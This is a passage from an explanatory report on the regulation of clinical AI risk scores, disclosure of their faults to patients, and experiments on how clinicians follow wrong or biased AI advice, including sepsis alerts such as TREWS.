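| Deterioration, from hourly heart rate and oxygen readings, with an alert | Oversees it as a device |
| Sepsis or stroke, with an alarm | Oversees it as a device |

The FDA withholds enforcement in the slower cases only if just one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The National Law Review points out that the agency does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

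Olga's score analyses hourly readings, so it is almost certainly a medical device, but the FDA may not have reviewed it. When the agency announced in 2022 that sepsis alarms should count as devices, MedTech Dive reported that the records companies Epic and Cerner already had sepsis tools in use without FDA clearance.

None of the four conditions depends on whether the care is scarce. The heart failure score that left Anna without nurse visits could well fall outside device regulation, because it predicts admissions over a year and a clinician has plenty of time to review it. Yet it determines who gets one of 30 places, and Anna's doctor never received a recommendation to review.

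### What an adverse-event report captures

If the score is a device, federal reporting rules apply. A hospital has ten working days to tell the FDA and the manufacturer about a death that the device may have caused or contributed to. It reports serious injuries to the manufacturer. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Hospitals can report malfunctions but don't have to.

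These rules work well for an infusion pump that gives ten times the right dose, because a nurse can see the pump, the patient and the injury together. In March, nobody on Olga's ward had any reason to file a report. By July, the hospital knew of 24 serious outcomes, each with an average three in four chance of happening anyway. The phrase "may have contributed" is broad enough to cover all 24, but a cautious hospital lawyer could still argue that no individual record supports a report.

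The supplier's duty to report is clearer. Once it learns that its update can hide a patient's deterioration, it must report the malfunction because it could lead to a death, even if no harmed patient has been identified. It must also tell the FDA if it corrects the software to reduce a risk to health. Other hospitals would normally learn of the fault from the supplier's notice to customers, so the hospital protects more patients by telephoning the supplier promptly than by perfecting its own report.

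Even a careful report would understate the misallocation. The FDA might learn of one malfunction or 24 possible injuries, when 240 people did not get a visit because of the fault. If a score is not a medical device, none of these duties applies.

### The federal transparency rule and its repeal

Another US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic records systems. Its HTI-1 rule of 2023 required developers to tell users about the predictive tools they supplied with certified systems. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes this as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in those systems, covering 31 pieces of information about each tool.

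The HTI-1 final rule required developers to provide a plain-language description of their tools by 31 December 2024. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists among the contents of the description a tool's output, its intended use, the uses it was not designed for, its training data and whether it used particular demographic data. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the description to a nutrition label.

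ONC proposed in December 2025 to drop the requirement. The American Hospital Association asked it to keep the rule as it was, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The final rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, removes all the information requirements for predictive tools, along with the duty to manage their risks. These changes take effect on 28 December 2026. ONC scaled back many other parts of its proposal, removing only 14 of the 34 certification criteria it had wanted to abolish.

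ONC's general argument for HTI-5 is that certification work takes up developers' time without improving their products. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises hospitals to review their contracts, because much of what certification guaranteed will now depend on what they negotiate.

The repeal would make little direct difference to Olga. The information went to clinicians and other users of the software, not to patients, and described how a developer had built and tested a tool. A label written before January would not have mentioned an update that broke the score. A label also might not have exposed the fault in the care management score, since the industry already knew that the score predicted cost.

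Labels are more useful before a hospital buys a score. A buyer who sees that the developer never tested the score on people who speak little English can ask for that test. Hospitals can still write such demands into their contracts, along with a clause requiring prompt notice of faults, which would have helped more in this case. Large health systems have the lawyers and bargaining power to get these clauses. Independent hospitals probably have fewer lawyers and less bargaining power, and they were already less likely to monitor their models.

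### Discrimination by a score that ignores race and language

If Olga complained of discrimination, a relevant law would be Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The 2024 rule on Section 1557 (Federal Register, 2024) has a section on "patient care decision support tools". These include paper triage flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

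Hospitals must not discriminate through these tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Olga's score doesn't use national origin or language, and the care management score didn't use race, so a search of their inputs would not find these characteristics. The general ban still applies to both scores, but a hospital could do the required search carefully and miss the harm.

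In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the rule, and the health department announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce them. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* explains that those parts concerned gender identity, so the duties on decision tools, which hospitals have had to meet since 1 May 2025, remain in force. It is uncertain whether anyone will enforce these duties. The American College of Radiology noted that the department's intentions had become less clear because it had reorganised and had taken down several online guides to compliance.

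Even if strictly enforced, the section on decision tools would not require the hospital to write to Olga. She could file a complaint, but she would first have to find out that the hospital had used a score to rank her.

### What the hospital accreditor advises

In 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes clinicians and industry, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which is much more relevant to the case. It recommends a process for reporting adverse events and continuing errors to a hospital's leadership and its suppliers. It also asks for clear channels between the supplier and the people who monitor the tool, so that those people hear about updates that might call for an extra check. With such a channel, Olga's hospital might have tested the update in January.

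The guidance treats both biased output and a serious loss of performance after an update as patient safety events. Hospitals should record such an event internally and, where appropriate, send de-identified details to an independent organisation, such as a federally listed Patient Safety Organization. If the tool is a regulated device, they should also report the event through the FDA's channels.

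External reporting under this scheme is voluntary and confidential. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI argue that this encourages learning without burdensome regulation, and hospitals probably report more candidly if they don't fear publicity. But another hospital that installed the same update needs to know the product and version within days. An anonymised summary of lessons from several incidents could arrive too late or omit those details.

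The guidance recommends notifying patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and obtaining their consent where relevant. This advice covers the use of AI rather than errors in it, and each hospital decides what is appropriate. Robertson and Cohen (2026) observe in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* that it remains unclear in the United States who should set the rules, validate the models and pay when things go wrong.

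Professional ethics goes further on errors. Under the American Medical Association's code, doctors should disclose errors that may have harmed a patient. But Olga's doctor made no error and may not know about the one in the software.

### State notices that AI is in use

Some US states require notices about AI, but these laws fit risk scores poorly. California's AB 3030 covers messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, so it doesn't apply to a score that ranks patients for a nurse. Texas has two broader laws. One has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients since September 2025. The other has required providers since January 2026 to give notice when they use an AI system in relation to health care or treatment, normally by the date that care begins.

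The newer Texas law could cover Olga's score, although its notice requirement comes from a provision about people who interact with an AI system, and Olga never interacts with the score. A line in her admission papers might be enough to comply. She would learn from it that the hospital uses AI, but not that a score determines who gets a nurse's visit or that it had ranked her too low.

### Duties in Europe and the United Kingdom

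In the European Union, a score like Olga's would normally be a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which makes it a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. The hospital using the score is its "deployer" and will have to assign trained people to oversee it. The supplier must design the score so that these people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. If the hospital has reason to think the score is dangerous, it must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities.

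Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is barely long enough in this case. By late July, a hospital that kept them for only six months would have deleted the first weeks of data, and the analyst could no longer identify everyone the update had displaced.

These duties have been postponed until December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists individually, including triage of emergency patients, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them applies only to the listed uses. A patient might therefore be told about the score that ranks her in the emergency department but not about the one that later ranks her on the ward.

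EU device law already requires manufacturers to report serious incidents. Because that law deals with injuries, the AI Act will require incident reports for medical devices only for breaches of fundamental rights. Ranking patients lower because they speak another language might be such a breach.

In Great Britain, manufacturers must report serious incidents to the MHRA, and since June 2025 they have had at most 15 days to do so. Health workers and patients can report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. The MHRA can also tell a supplier to switch off a faulty calculator, as the QRISK2 fault showed.

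England also has a statutory duty of candour. Unlike the US federal rules above, it requires the provider to tell the patient. It applies after an unintended or unexpected incident during care that, in a health professional's reasonable opinion, reaches a set level of harm. The provider must tell the patient or a representative in person as soon as reasonably practicable, give a true account of what it knows, apologise and follow up in writing.

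For NHS bodies, the test includes incidents that "could result in" death or at least moderate harm. Read broadly, this covers all 240 patients, since a deteriorating patient who misses a visit could easily come to harm. But under the regulation, a death counts only if it relates directly to the incident rather than to the natural course of the illness. A clinician who reviews the 24 records one at a time will conclude in each case that the illness was the more likely cause. Each conclusion could be justified, but the hospital would then tell none of the six families and patients whom the update had harmed.

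The professional duty of candour gives doctors and nurses more discretion. The UK's medical and nursing regulators tell them to be open when something goes wrong and causes harm or distress, and to use their judgement about near misses.

### What patients know, and what they want to know

Patients seldom learn that a hospital has scored them. In 2020, STAT reported that one of Minnesota's largest health systems had used a model to help plan the discharge of tens of thousands of patients, and that few if any of them knew about it. Sarah Meredith learned of the UK liver score only by accident.

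Most people say they would want to be told if AI played a part in their care. When Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 2,000 US adults for *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, about 63% said it was "very true" that they would want this notice, and only about 5% said it was not true at all.

The survey is good evidence that most people want to be told, but people tend to say yes to information when they don't have to give anything up for it, and respondents weren't choosing between a notice and ten more minutes with a nurse. The question was also about AI in general, which makes many people think of a chatbot or a robot. A regression that ranks ward patients might worry them less. Wanting to know that a score exists is also different from wanting a letter about a fault that may or may not have hurt you.

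### Should the hospital write to Olga?

If a hospital keeps the inputs and the old software behind a faulty ranked list, it can produce the correct list and identify the patients it passed over, as the analyst did for Olga, though it can't tell which of them it harmed. The usual objection to telling displaced patients, that nobody knows who they are, therefore doesn't hold for these lists. It does hold for many alerts, such as the false sepsis alarm that called a nurse away from Neil.

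That uncertainty makes the letters hard to write. If the hospital writes to all 240 people, it sends 40 letters for each patient harmed. Many recipients will have gone home well and will wonder whether something is wrong with them. Their calls will take staff time, and a vague letter could discourage some from coming back, just as news of the QRISK2 fault might have led patients to stop taking their statins. If the hospital writes only to the 24 patients who died or needed intensive care, or to their families, it sends four letters for each person harmed.

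Large safety incidents pose the same problem. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Dudzinski, Hébert and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2010) examines events such as the use of badly cleaned instruments on thousands of people, nearly all of whom come to no harm. It concludes that hospitals should disclose such events by default, even when the risk to each patient is low, unless they have a strong ethical reason not to.

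Patients who are told that instruments were dirty can have a blood test. Olga's case for being told is weaker, because she can't go back and have her visit in March. If she recovered fully, the letter would give her an explanation and perhaps grounds for a complaint, but no treatment. Someone who left intensive care with damaged kidneys may still need follow-up, and families may want to know why nobody came. Anna's case is stronger, because she could still have her nurse visits if she learned of the error in time. US kidney programmes wrote to every candidate on their lists for a similar reason, since the lost waiting time could still be restored.

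Patients and their families can also find errors that the hospital has missed. The analyst's list of 240 names includes only people whose confusion test was blank. It would leave out a man whose nurse guessed at his answers because he couldn't understand the questions. His daughter might remember this, but the hospital would learn of it only if she heard about the fault and called.

The hospital should therefore speak personally to the 24 patients or their families, including those it believes would have deteriorated anyway, and explain that it can't be sure. For everyone else, a public notice in the languages the patients speak, with a phone number, would cause less alarm than 216 letters and still let people ask about their own care. Patrick doesn't need a letter, because his unnecessary visit did him no harm.

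## Experiments that gave clinicians wrong advice

Nobody on Olga's ward knew in March that her score was too low, so the hospital's records can't show how many doctors would have caught the error if they had checked. Researchers can study how clinicians respond to wrong advice by deliberately including errors in the advice they give them. In most of these experiments, clinicians followed many of the errors, often even when they had long experience or were shown an explanation. They also tended to do better when the advice was correct, so the overall effect of the advice depends heavily on how often it is wrong.

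### A model that predicted pneumonia from age

In acute respiratory failure, the lungs can't take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The cause may be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which need different treatments but are often hard for doctors to tell apart. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues used this problem to test how hospital clinicians respond to a biased AI model (*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2023). Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took their online survey between April 2022 and January 2023.

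The clinicians surveyed read nine vignettes, each giving a patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they assessed all three diseases separately. According to The Hospitalist, they worked through two vignettes without help, six with predictions from an AI model and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

Three of the six AI vignettes came with a standard model and three with a biased one. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the biases. The researchers assigned each clinician at random to one of them:

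| Disease | The biased model always gave a high likelihood if |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | The patient's body mass index was 30 or more |
| COPD | The researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray |

For the other two diseases, the clinician saw the standard predictions. The researchers also chose at random which clinicians would see an explanation with each prediction, in the form of a heatmap that colours the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model most.

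Rosa, an invented 84-year-old patient, is short of breath because of heart failure. The biased model gives her a high likelihood of pneumonia because of her age, and a doctor who believes it may prescribe antibiotics she doesn't need. If Rosa did have pneumonia, the same prediction would be correct, but only by chance. The bias therefore mainly harms people who don't have the disease, and most of the lost accuracy in the experiment came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have.

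Without the model, clinicians made 73% of the assessments correctly. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the figures with it:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. Two thirds of the participants didn't know that an AI model could be systematically biased against some groups of patients. The survey closed nearly four years ago, so clinicians may be more alert to this now. The participants were younger than average, with a median age of 34, and they were answering a web survey, not treating patients.

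AuntMinnieEurope reports that 572 clinicians took part in the study, but the trial's registration and Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* both give 457. That is the better figure for the experiment, because 231 clinicians were assigned to predictions alone and 226 to predictions with heatmaps. AuntMinnieEurope doesn't explain its number, but the other 115 may have started the survey without getting far enough to count.

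### Why the heatmaps did not help much

The researchers had expected the heatmaps to expose the biased model, a "pneumonia" model that they had actually trained to predict age. In an example published by e-HAIL, a University of Michigan website, the colours fall on the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where the model could detect age from bone density. Although pneumonia is a lung infection, some clinicians who saw this heatmap still diagnosed it in a patient who didn't have it. Overall, heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

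A heatmap shows where a model found its evidence but not what the evidence was. A busy clinician could assume that a bright patch over a collarbone roughly marks the lung behind it. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before it can help them. This is a problem for the US rule that leaves some decision software unregulated if a professional can review the basis for its recommendations. The clinicians in this experiment could see part of that basis, and most of the harm remained.

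Explanations have not helped much more in later tests. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

An August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* found that an AI prediction with a written explanation can be more persuasive than a prediction alone. Primary care doctors and members of the public looked at pictures of skin lesions and chose a diagnosis. Some saw only an AI prediction, some also saw an explanation written by a language model, and others saw pictures of similar lesions. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that wrong predictions lowered the public's accuracy by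 14.6% when shown alone and by 21.1% when shown with a written explanation. The explanations also often made people more confident in a wrong answer.

The doctors were harder to mislead and more willing to reject an explanation that conflicted with their own judgement. AI support made them 25.8% more accurate with the prediction alone and 17.7% more accurate with the explanation, but the difference between the two was not significant. Explanations did help the doctors judge when they were likely to be right, which could be useful on a ward if unsure doctors then asked a colleague or ordered another test.

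An explanation probably helps only if the reader knows enough to find the flaw. This would account for the difference between doctors and the public, and may partly explain the earlier result, since hospital doctors are less used to reading X-rays than radiologists are. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found that explanations can increase trust in AI but may also make clinicians trust incorrect advice. They recommend that researchers aim for appropriate trust, where clinicians rely on the advice only when it is reliable.

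### Ten correct suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues published a better-known experiment in the same year as Jabbour's. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. Each suggestion gave a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

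Radiologists with little experience chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These falls are much larger than the 11 points in Jabbour's experiment, but the two studies made different comparisons. Jabbour and colleagues compared biased advice with no advice, while Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong advice with correct advice. The falls in the second study therefore combine the harm of a wrong suggestion with the loss of help from a correct one. Choosing one of several grades is also harder than deciding whether a disease is present.

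The radiologists had reason to trust the system after the first ten mammograms, because a careful reader could agree with each of its suggestions. But those ten cases made the system look more accurate than it turned out to be. A system that is wrong 30% of the time, as this one was afterwards, would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time (0.7 to the power of 10). The radiologists' trust was therefore partly a reasonable response to misleading evidence. Still, ten cases are too few to justify much trust, since even a system that is wrong 20% of the time would get them all right about 11% of the time.

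Hospital staff can go through the same sequence. The nurses on Olga's ward had used a reliable list until January, but their good experience with the old software was no evidence that the update was reliable. A score that passes a silent trial and later drifts would mislead staff in the same way.

Clinicians also defer to wrong advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

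The system in the mammogram experiment always suggested something, so it could only lead radiologists into commission errors. Neil's case is closer to an omission error, because his infection raised no alert. In another experiment described by Sánchez, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Ten readers are too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors. Still, the result suggests that a missing prompt can reassure readers who would otherwise have found the cancer.

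### How far experience protects

Experience reduced the harm in the mammogram experiment without removing it. Two experiments from 2025 disagree about how much protection it gives.

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students to diagnose 21 pictures of children's eardrums. They had 30 seconds for each picture and chose between a normal eardrum, an acute infection and fluid behind the eardrum. They then diagnosed the same pictures again with probabilities from a fictitious AI system, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 pictures and the wrong one for three.

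In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in arteries, on brain scans. On some scans, the AI marked harmless features as aneurysms. The researchers counted how often readers still gave these scans the lowest suspicion rating.

| Experiment | Comparison | Least experienced | Most experienced |
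|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Correct suggestion → wrong suggestion | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Eardrums | No suggestion → wrong suggestion | 35% → 17% | 56% → 36% |
| Brain scans | No AI → false alarm | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

The very experienced readers in the brain-scan experiment were apparently unaffected by false alarms, but this finding is based on only 30 readings under each condition. Hedman and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that their most experienced doctors were not misled. Accuracy in that group fell by 20 points when the suggestion was wrong, slightly more than among students.

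The mistake comes from how they measured automation bias. For diagnoses that participants had got right on their own but the AI contradicted, they divided the number changed to a wrong answer by the number kept. A result above 1 counted as being misled. The most experienced doctors scored 0.9, which means they abandoned nine correct diagnoses for every ten they kept, or 47%. That is lower than the students' 58%, but too high to conclude that the AI did not mislead them.

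Experience did help in that the most experienced doctors were more accurate to begin with. Even after the wrong suggestions, they were right about as often as students who received none. Jackson and colleagues also found mixed results across the wider literature. Experienced clinicians may also gain less from correct advice because they make fewer errors. A hospital therefore can't assume that its senior doctors will catch a faulty score.

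### Language models and a traffic light

A language model's fluent sentences may make its wrong answers harder to spot. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a trial to measure how far doctors would rely on mistakes in ChatGPT-4o's advice. According to Sánchez, the 44 doctors who took part had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI and could choose whether to consult the model. The researchers randomly gave some of them its unaltered suggestions and the others suggestions with serious errors in three of six written cases.

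Doctors who received suggestions containing errors reasoned less accurately. The training course did not prevent this, but it may have reduced the harm. The trial couldn't test that because it had no comparison group of untrained doctors.

The same group tried a different remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026. This time, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted serious errors in the advice for three. The remedy combined a note on ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests, to give doctors realistic expectations, with a warning for each case. The warning showed the average of three other language models' ratings of the advice, as a number and a traffic light.

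Doctors who received this "nudge" scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true effect could be anything from negligible to very useful. The trial tested the note and the traffic light together, so it can't show whether doctors benefited from one or the other.

The traffic light seems more likely to have made the difference, because it showed doctors which advice to doubt. The students in Skitka's flight simulator also knew that their aid could fail, but a general warning doesn't identify which advice to check. The traffic light is a second opinion, though, and it can only be as good as the models behind it. They may find a planted error more easily than one that language models tend to share. If all three had made the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light would have given doctors more reason to trust the wrong advice.

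A hospital could build a similar check for a risk score by calculating it in two independent ways and warning staff when the results differ. This would have caught that Harriet's arthritis was missing if the second calculation had used a different table of codes. It would not have helped Isaac, because a second model trained to predict cost would probably have produced a similar score.

### Could they tell good advice from bad?

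Correct advice helped in most of these experiments. The eardrum study found one of the larger gains: accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on the pictures where the AI was right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support raised the probability of a right decision tenfold, while wrong support made people less accurate than they were without AI. The tenfold figure must refer to odds, since a probability already above 10% can't rise tenfold.

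AI support has also improved results for real patients. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, summarised by Sánchez, radiologists using AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each mammogram, the standard method. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI, so the lower workload does not seem to have led to more missed cancers.

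Clinicians may do better with correct advice without being able to recognise that it is correct. The eardrum study tests this ability more directly because it recorded each participant's diagnosis before and after the AI's suggestion. The table covers every case in which the AI contradicted a correct diagnosis or suggested the right one to a participant who had been wrong.

| Own diagnosis | AI suggestion | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
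|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 784 | 746 |
| Right | Wrong | 148 | 174 |

Participants corrected 51% of their mistakes when the AI gave the right answer, and abandoned 54% of their correct diagnoses when it contradicted them. Although these rates were similar, participants did better overall because the AI was right far more often than wrong.

The same people made both of the errors that worry hospitals. In 174 cases they gave up a correct diagnosis, and in 746 they ignored advice that would have corrected a wrong one. The comparison exaggerates how gullible they were, because the three pictures with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest. Only 41% of participants had diagnosed them correctly alone, and people may reasonably doubt themselves more about a hard picture. Some would probably have changed their answers on a second look without any AI, but no group repeated the test unaided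 to show how many.

### The net effect depends on the error rate

Hedman and colleagues made their AI wrong on 3 of 21 pictures. If they had made it wrong on more, their headline result would have looked very different. In their results, correct suggestions raised accuracy by 16 percentage points (67% to 83%) and wrong ones lowered it by 16 (41% to 25%). If these effects stay the same whatever the error rate:

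3 wrong suggestions in 21: (18 × 16 − 3 × 16) / 21 = +11.4 points;

9 wrong suggestions in 21: (12 × 16 − 9 × 16) / 21 = +2.3 points.

If the same doctors reacted the same way in both experiments, the AI would look very helpful in one and barely useful in the other. An error rate of nine in 21 is plausible. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested a real model that had performed well in the laboratory but got 9 of 21 clinical examinations wrong. Only nine of the examinations showed an injury or disease, so a person who called every one normal would have been right as often as the model. The model still helped the 94 radiographers and students in most circumstances, but not when it was wrong.

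The calculation also depends on which of Hedman and colleagues' figures are used. Their count of individual decisions gives an accuracy of 78% for the pictures with correct suggestions, but they report 83%. Using the count, the net effect of the AI would be +6.8 points with three wrong suggestions and −1.0 (slight harm) with nine.

People might also react differently if errors were more common. Participants in Rainey and colleagues' experiment reported less trust in the AI at the end than at the start, although each saw only three examinations. Less trust would reduce both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit from correct advice.

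Some of the error rates in these experiments are higher than hospitals would tolerate in a diagnostic tool. Half the cases in the language-model trials contained planted errors, and Sánchez considers 12 wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms far above the rate for systems in clinical use. But most alerts from a risk score for a rare event can be false, as were about seven in eight from version 1 of the Epic sepsis model in Michigan. After answering dozens of false alarms, a nurse may trust the next alert less than a radiologist trusts a suggestion that follows ten correct ones.

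An average can also hide who is harmed. Take Jabbour and colleagues' results for predictions without heatmaps, and suppose that a model biased against people over 80 gives bad advice for 10% of a hospital's patients and sound advice for the rest:

90% × 2.9 − 10% × 11.3 = +1.5 points.

The hospital would find that its clinicians had become more accurate overall, even though its oldest patients got worse diagnoses than they would have without the model. Overall accuracy would fall only if the bias affected more than about 20% of patients. A hospital that tests how its staff work with a score therefore needs separate results for each group of patients, just as it does when it tests the score alone.

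### One patient at a time

Most of these experiments asked clinicians for a diagnosis from an image or a written case. Fewer of them tested treatment decisions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, published in September 2026, notes that most randomised studies of language-model support have used written cases or structured tasks. It tested spoken advice during simulated consultations and still found signs of overreliance. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 study of treatment decisions, clinicians chose insulin doses for ten cases with deliberately scrambled explanations.

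The harm might be larger or smaller on a ward. An editorial published with Jabbour and colleagues' study warned that time pressure would probably make automation bias worse. But survey answers can't hurt a patient, so a doctor on a ward might check more carefully before giving Rosa an antibiotic.

Few of the experiments used anything like a risk score. The respiratory failure and eardrum studies came closest, because their models gave a likelihood for each disease. But those models estimated whether a patient had a disease now, which a clinician could check against an X-ray or a picture of the eardrum. Anna's 41% is the estimated chance of a future admission. Clinicians can't check it at the time, so they might accept a wrong forecast more readily than a wrong diagnosis. They might also give a forecast less weight, since it doesn't tell them what to do.

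In almost all of the experiments, participants dealt with one case at a time, so accepting a wrong suggestion for one patient took nothing away from another. To study misallocation, researchers could give nurses the records of ten patients with heart failure and ask them to choose three for home visits. Some of the nurses would also see a ranked list with one planted error. If experts had already estimated how much each patient would gain from home visits, the researchers could calculate how much benefit each group of nurses lost through its choices. They could also see whether nurses who doubted Bernard's score went on to look for Anna.

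## How clinicians respond to live alerts in hospitals

Participants in an experiment usually have to look at each suggestion before they can finish a case, but a doctor on a ward can leave an alert unopened, or open it and disagree. Hospital records contain many examples of both, along with thousands of cases in which doctors agreed with an alert that may have been wrong. It is harder to learn whether the alerts helped patients, because few hospitals have chosen at random which wards receive them.

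### An icon in the patient list

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine-learning sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) reports how clinicians responded to the alert at five hospitals in and around Maryland between April 2018 and March 2020.

TREWS puts an icon beside the patient's name in the electronic record, rather than paging anyone or opening a pop-up box. A clinician who clicks on the icon sees what triggered the alert, the estimated risks of sepsis and death, and which sepsis treatments the patient has had. The clinician can also answer an optional question about whether the patient has sepsis now. A nurse can also check the patient first and pass the alert on.

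Unlike version 1 of the Epic sepsis model, TREWS does not use antibiotic orders. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, clinicians' feedback also led the developers to hold back alerts at one hospital until the patient showed some sign of organ dysfunction. This probably reduced false alarms but gave clinicians somewhat less warning.

TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 visits, including 82% of the 9,805 that involved sepsis. Clinicians entered an answer for 89% of the flagged visits and did so within three hours for 73%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated. The published figures also make it possible to work out roughly how these answers compared with sepsis criteria that the researchers applied to the records afterwards:

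| Clinician's answer | Met the criteria | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Not sepsis | about 2,200 | about 15,400 | 17,599 |
| Total | about 7,600 | about 20,600 | 28,243 |

Clinicians dismissed about three quarters of the alerts for patients who did not meet the criteria. As a result, 51% of the alerts they confirmed were correct, compared with 27% of all the alerts they evaluated.

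Doctors also confirmed 5,256 alerts for patients who did not meet the criteria. Some of these may be commission errors, in which doctors accepted a diagnosis because the software suggested it. But the criteria are imperfect. They require organ damage, which a patient treated early enough may never develop. Henry and colleagues did not measure unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions, so it is unknown how many of these patients took antibiotics they didn't need.

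The researchers also examined dismissals in 2,463 patients with sepsis whose alerts clinicians answered within three hours. None had an antibiotic order before the alert, and nearly all later had at least four days of antibiotics, which suggests that their doctors came to believe they had a serious infection. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%). Dismissals were more common in the evening and at night, and for patients who were younger, had other severe illness or lacked the usual symptoms. Doctors could learn the most from a warning about patients without the usual symptoms. Some dismissals may still have been right at the time, because clinicians were answering whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, and an early alert can arrive before sepsis begins.

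### Prompt and late responders

Among patients with sepsis, those whose TREWS alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had antibiotics ordered a median of 1.85 hours sooner (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00) than those whose alert was dismissed or still unanswered by then. A companion study in *Nature Medicine* in 2022 compared deaths in a similar way. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on clinical AI, describes that study as a trial that showed lower mortality and shorter organ failure. Scientific American also called it a trial and reported that its results suggested TREWS had led to earlier diagnosis and fewer deaths.

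It was a cohort study that did not randomly assign patients to a prompt or a late response. An alert with no effect could produce a similar gap in treatment times. In a hypothetical group of 100 flagged patients with sepsis, 60 have obvious signs, and their doctors will order antibiotics after one hour with or without an alert. The other 40 have vague signs and will wait four hours. Doctors promptly confirm 50 of the obvious cases and 10 of the vague ones.

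Average wait with prompt confirmation = (50 × 1 + 10 × 4) / 60 = 1.5 hours;

average wait without it = (10 × 1 + 30 × 4) / 40 = 3.25 hours.

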